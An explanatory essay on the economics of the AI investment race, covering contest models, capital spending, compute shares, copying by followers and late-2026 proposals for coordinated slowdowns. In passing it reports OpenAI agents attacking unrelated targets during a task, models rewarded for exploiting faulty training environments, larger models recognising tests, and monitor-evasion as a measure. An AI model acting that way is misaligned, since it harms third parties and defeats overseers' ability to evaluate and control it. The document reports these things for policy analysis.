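If B holds back, A earns $60 billion by investing and $50 billion by holding back. If B invests, A earns $20 billion by investing and $10 billion by holding back. Investing earns A $10 billion more either way, and the same is true for B. So both invest and earn $20 billion each, although each would have earned $50 billion if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

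The result depends on how many customers a better model attracts. In the example, investing costs a firm $30 billion and moves $40 billion of profit to it from the other firm. If it moved only $20 billion, each firm would do better not to invest, whatever the other did. Firms therefore have less reason to invest when customers are slow to switch or hardly notice the difference between two models. Pichai said on the same call that models were converging toward similar basic capabilities, which would make it harder to win customers with a slightly better one.

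Investment may also enlarge the market. If better models raised the total from $100 billion to $180 billion when both firms invest, each would earn $60 billion, more than if both had held back, even though they would still be competing.

### How much a contest costs

The table allows only one size of investment. A standard model of contests, which economists usually credit to Gordon Tullock, lets each firm choose its own. Several equal firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend y has an expected profit of

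V × x / (x + y) − x

An extra dollar raises the expected prize by V × y / (x + y)², and the firm stops spending when this falls to one dollar. If there are n firms and all spend the same, y is (n − 1) × x, and solving for x gives

x = V × (n − 1) / n²

For a prize of $100 billion:

| Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25.0 billion | $50 billion | $25.0 billion |
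| 3 | $22.2 billion | $67 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 5 | $16.0 billion | $80 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 10 | $9.0 billion | $90 billion | $1.0 billion |

When there are more competitors, each firm spends less, but total spending rises because more firms are spending. A single firm without rivals would need to spend almost nothing to win the prize.

In this model, rivals don't keep outbidding each other. When two firms compete for a prize worth V, a firm's best reply to a rival that spends y is to spend √(V × y) − y. If the prize is $100 billion and the rival spends $25 billion, the best reply is also $25 billion. If the rival doubles its spending to $50 billion, the best reply falls to about $21 billion, because matching the rival is no longer worth the money. Spending keeps rising only if something else changes, such as the size of the prize. If the prize grows tenfold, so does every firm's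 spending, so a more optimistic view of what AI will earn raises all the budgets together.

How much firms spend also depends on how strongly spending affects their chance of winning. In the example so far, a firm that spends twice as much as its rival is twice as likely to win. If it were four times as likely, two firms would each spend $50 billion, and their combined spending would equal the full value of the prize.

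This model of competition leaves out what the spending produces. In it, spending only decides who wins, as it largely does when two firms lobby for the same government contract. AI spending also trains models that people find useful, and firms that lose still have working data centers. Five firms could spend $80 billion competing for $100 billion and create far more value than that for their users. The model also assumes that one winner takes everything, whereas several developers sell AI models at the same time.

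### Why a larger market may still have few firms

In most markets, growth makes room for more sellers. If every firm needs a $5 billion factory and the market yields $20 billion in total profit before factory costs, four firms can survive. If that profit grows to $100 billion, twenty can. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some markets do not work this way.

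John Sutton's explanation concerns fixed costs that firms choose, such as research and advertising. If customers respond to quality, and a firm can improve quality by spending more before it sells anything, a bigger market makes higher spending worthwhile. As the market grows, the leading firms spend more and newcomers have to match them. Much of the growth goes into higher fixed costs, and the number of large firms stays small. Sutton studied 20 food and drink industries in six countries, where this spending was mostly on advertising.

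The contest model shows the same effect if spending is decisive enough. If a firm that spends twice as much as its rival is 2^r times as likely to win, each of n firms competing for a prize worth V spends r × V × (n − 1) / n². The firms cover their costs only if n is no more than r / (r − 1), which is three firms when r is 1.5 and five when r is 1.25. This limit does not depend on V, so a prize of $10 trillion supports no more firms than a prize of $10 billion, but each firm spends a thousand times as much.

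Training a model fits this theory well. The developer pays for the run before the model has any customers, and the cost is the same however many people use the result. Amodei's forecast of three or four large developers, which he based on the cost of entry, is also consistent with the theory. The theory is less convincing where customers want different things. A firm that needs the best programming assistant and a person who wants cheap translation can choose different models, and a small developer can survive by serving one of them. The theory also does not specify how much a developer must spend to be one of the few, since that depends on what the others choose to spend.

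### Capital expenditure and cash in 2026

In the second quarter of 2024, Alphabet reported capital expenditure of $13 billion, mostly for servers and data centers, and expected to spend about $12 billion or more in each of the remaining quarters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) finds that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70% a year, doubling roughly every 16 months. Global capital expenditure on AI was approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of the world's economic output and equal to 3% of US output.

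This spending now takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. The effect shows up first in *free cash flow*, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. Take an invented company whose cash from operations grows by a healthy 20% a year while its capital expenditure grows by 70%:

| Year | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion |
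| 2 | $144 billion | $51 billion | $93 billion |
| 3 | $173 billion | $87 billion | $86 billion |
| 4 | $207 billion | $147 billion | $60 billion |
| 5 | $249 billion | $251 billion | −$2 billion |

For three years little seems to change. By the fifth year, the business has doubled and has no cash left over, so it has to slow down, spend its savings or borrow. The hyperscalers' heavy borrowing in 2026 fits this pattern. Reported profit reacts more slowly because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years the company uses it, as depreciation. Alphabet's finance chief told investors in 2024 that depreciation would weigh on profit margins in the following quarter.

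Epoch AI estimates how fast spending would have to grow after 2027, starting from a rough figure of $1 trillion that year. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year. If the whole industry had to grow that fast, and a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation each year as the year before, spending would have to rise 2.9-fold annually, to $2.9 trillion in 2028 and more than $8 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would still add chips every year, so progress would continue.

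### How much computing power five laboratories use

A laboratory's computing power is not the same as its parent company's capital expenditure, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and Google and Meta use many of theirs for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates what each laboratory uses for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip, and the estimates are for December 2025:

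| Laboratory | Best estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for the top two overlap so much that either could have been in the lead. Google and Meta are hard to estimate because outsiders don't know how they divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and services such as feed recommendations. OpenAI is easier to estimate because it has disclosed the electrical power of its data centers, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, about 17-fold in those two years, because newer chips do more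 with the same electrical power. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025.

The five laboratories together had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. The leading laboratories have therefore been able to grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 80% after five years. While laboratories can still increase their share, competition between them partly affects who gets the chips rather than how many are built.

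### Customers' demand as another explanation

Firms may be spending more simply because demand exceeds what they can supply. Google's quarterly cloud revenue first exceeded $10 billion in mid-2024. Two years later it was growing by 82% a year, which Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributes to strong demand for AI infrastructure and services. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% that year.

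The rental price is the most informative of these figures, because prices should have fallen if the industry had built far more than anyone needed. The analyst who questioned Pichai in July 2024 had suggested the industry might be overbuilt by 2025. In the spring of 2026 the industry was short of chips, so Pichai's choice looked right, at least up to then.

But some of the demand comes from competition between the firms. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the shortage, and both buy compute for research as well as for customers. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for serving users, which depends directly on customer demand. The research and training half is a bet on future models that a laboratory trying to keep up with its rivals would make even if its present customers were satisfied. Research and training took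 the larger share in 2024, so OpenAI's growth has been shifting toward serving users.

Some firms also supply chips to their competitors. SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data center, Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. Google also supplies Anthropic with chips. A firm would be unlikely to supply a rival if only one of them could win. These deals suggest that at least some chip owners prefer a reliable income from the boom to a slightly better chance of beating their competitors.

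The effects of demand and rivalry are hard to separate because customers want the best available model, which makes a rival's better model dangerous. Investment by a frontier firm without close competitors would show how much demand alone explains, but no such firm exists. Demand probably accounts for most of the growth in computing for cloud customers, and rivalry probably has its largest effect on the size and timing of research budgets.

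### Followers who copy

A leader's investment is worth less if others can copy the result. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares followers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind. A follower can use *distillation*, which means training its model on the answers of a better one. It can also adopt methods the leader has shown to work and, months later, buy datasets and practice tasks for reinforcement learning at a much lower price. Stolen secrets and conversations between researchers also help followers keep up.

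Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation shortens the gap by about 6.5 months. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Direct evidence for distillation's effect on the gap is scarce, and ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of copying together shorten it by a little more.

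Suppose a developer spends $20 billion on a model that earns an extra $2 billion for every month it stays ahead. A 13-month lead brings in $26 billion, a profit of $6 billion. If copying cuts the lead to 6.5 months, it brings in only $13 billion, and the developer loses $7 billion. Every developer would then prefer that somebody else went first, whereas in the payoff table each firm wants to invest regardless of what the other does.

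But copying has not stopped the leaders from spending. A firm about to lose its advantage can train its next model sooner, so short leads may result in more frequent training runs, if each run still pays for itself. Leaders can also make copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers obtain by 90% to 99%, but it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. In programming, a model's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden, because it edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer.

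### Proposals for joint restraint

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that had nothing to do with their task, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. The plan has three parts:

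1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and that Altman promised to admit outside evaluators as well. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the idea a "Cold War playbook". So the contest model applies to governments too, and each saw more to lose from stopping than from continuing.

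On November 22, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) gives one example of a milestone for this, a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's chain of thought. Pachocki's essay did not set the first limit or say who would check it. In a passage Mint quotes, Pachocki argues that most surprising new abilities come from better prediction, so a limit on perplexity would work however much of the research AI was doing by then.

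Altman and Brockman took up the idea at the end of the month in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and they want developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Their case for shared standards resembles the reasoning behind the payoff table. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were applying similar standards. If every firm follows the same rule, the more careful firm does not lose customers to the less careful one.

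In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at about the same time, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI develops its own successors. He opposes a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because he believes powerful AI can be built safely.

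### Why a limit on loss is hard to design

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness but objected to a limit based on pretraining loss, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Two of his three objections were that the measure misses progress from reinforcement learning, as the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 showed, and that it is easy to manipulate. A developer could change the training method so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays as capable.

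For example, suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and these probabilities are accurate. Its average loss is 0.50. If the developer flattens the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss rises to 0.59, but the same token is still the most likely. An auditor could find and reverse this trick, but changes in the training data or method would be harder to detect.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage of training. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practices tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A model rewarded for exploiting a fault can learn to maximize its score instead of doing the task.

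Some of Anthropic's own results suggest that larger pretrained models behave better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that scores on an automated test for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, fall from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the large Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that larger models are also more likely to recognize a test, so part of the improvement may not appear in ordinary use. If it does, a limit on loss would restrict the stage of training that does less harm.

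Kaplan would combine loss with measures of the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors and its contribution to AI research. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to build the next. This would close the gap that o3 exposes, but several measures are harder to agree on than one, and companies would have to share more of what they now keep secret. OpenAI acknowledged that even publishing the loss gives competitors a clearer picture of its position.

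### Antitrust law and the charge of regulatory capture

Antitrust law is normally meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back. In the payoff table, such an agreement would raise the two firms' combined profit from $40 billion to $100 billion, and customers would get worse models. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had acknowledged in the September essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

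A law would remove most of that legal risk, but it invites the charge of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan. The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit set near the best existing models would keep today's leaders in front and save them the cost of defending their position. But the proposed rules would apply mainly to the most advanced developers, who would have to delay their own products. A proposal can serve a firm's interests and still reduce a real danger, so the charge is a reason to examine details such as who does the auditing and whether the rules make it harder for new firms to enter.

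### Slowing down alone

Companies have already slowed down without an agreement. OpenAI paused in September. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Earlier in the year it held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei said the company had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead by doing so.

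Outsiders cannot confirm most of this. Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates of the training run, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. The post still argues that some delay took place, because Anthropic also mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors.

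The contest model suggests that a short delay reduces a firm's profit only slightly, while a long one reduces it much more. With two firms and a prize of $100 billion, each spends $25 billion and expects a profit of $25 billion. If one firm is more careful and cuts its spending to $16 billion, the other's most profitable response is to spend $24 billion. The careful firm's expected profit falls by only $1 billion, but its rival's rises by $11 billion. If the careful firm cuts its spending to $4 billion, its expected profit drops to $16 billion and its rival's climbs to $64 billion. The rival spends less in each case only because it needs less to win, and it has no reason to be more careful.

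A leading company may influence others by example. Amodei says Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the same practices. He accepts that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too, and the safety standards they copy are still inadequate.

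A country with a large lead has more room to slow down than a company does. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling contributes equally, then halving American laboratories' compute would set them back a little over three months. The United States would still be ahead of China, and ChinaTalk concludes that the country could probably regulate its own laboratories without waiting for China to agree. A company whose nearest rival is a few months behind could lose its whole lead to the same delay.
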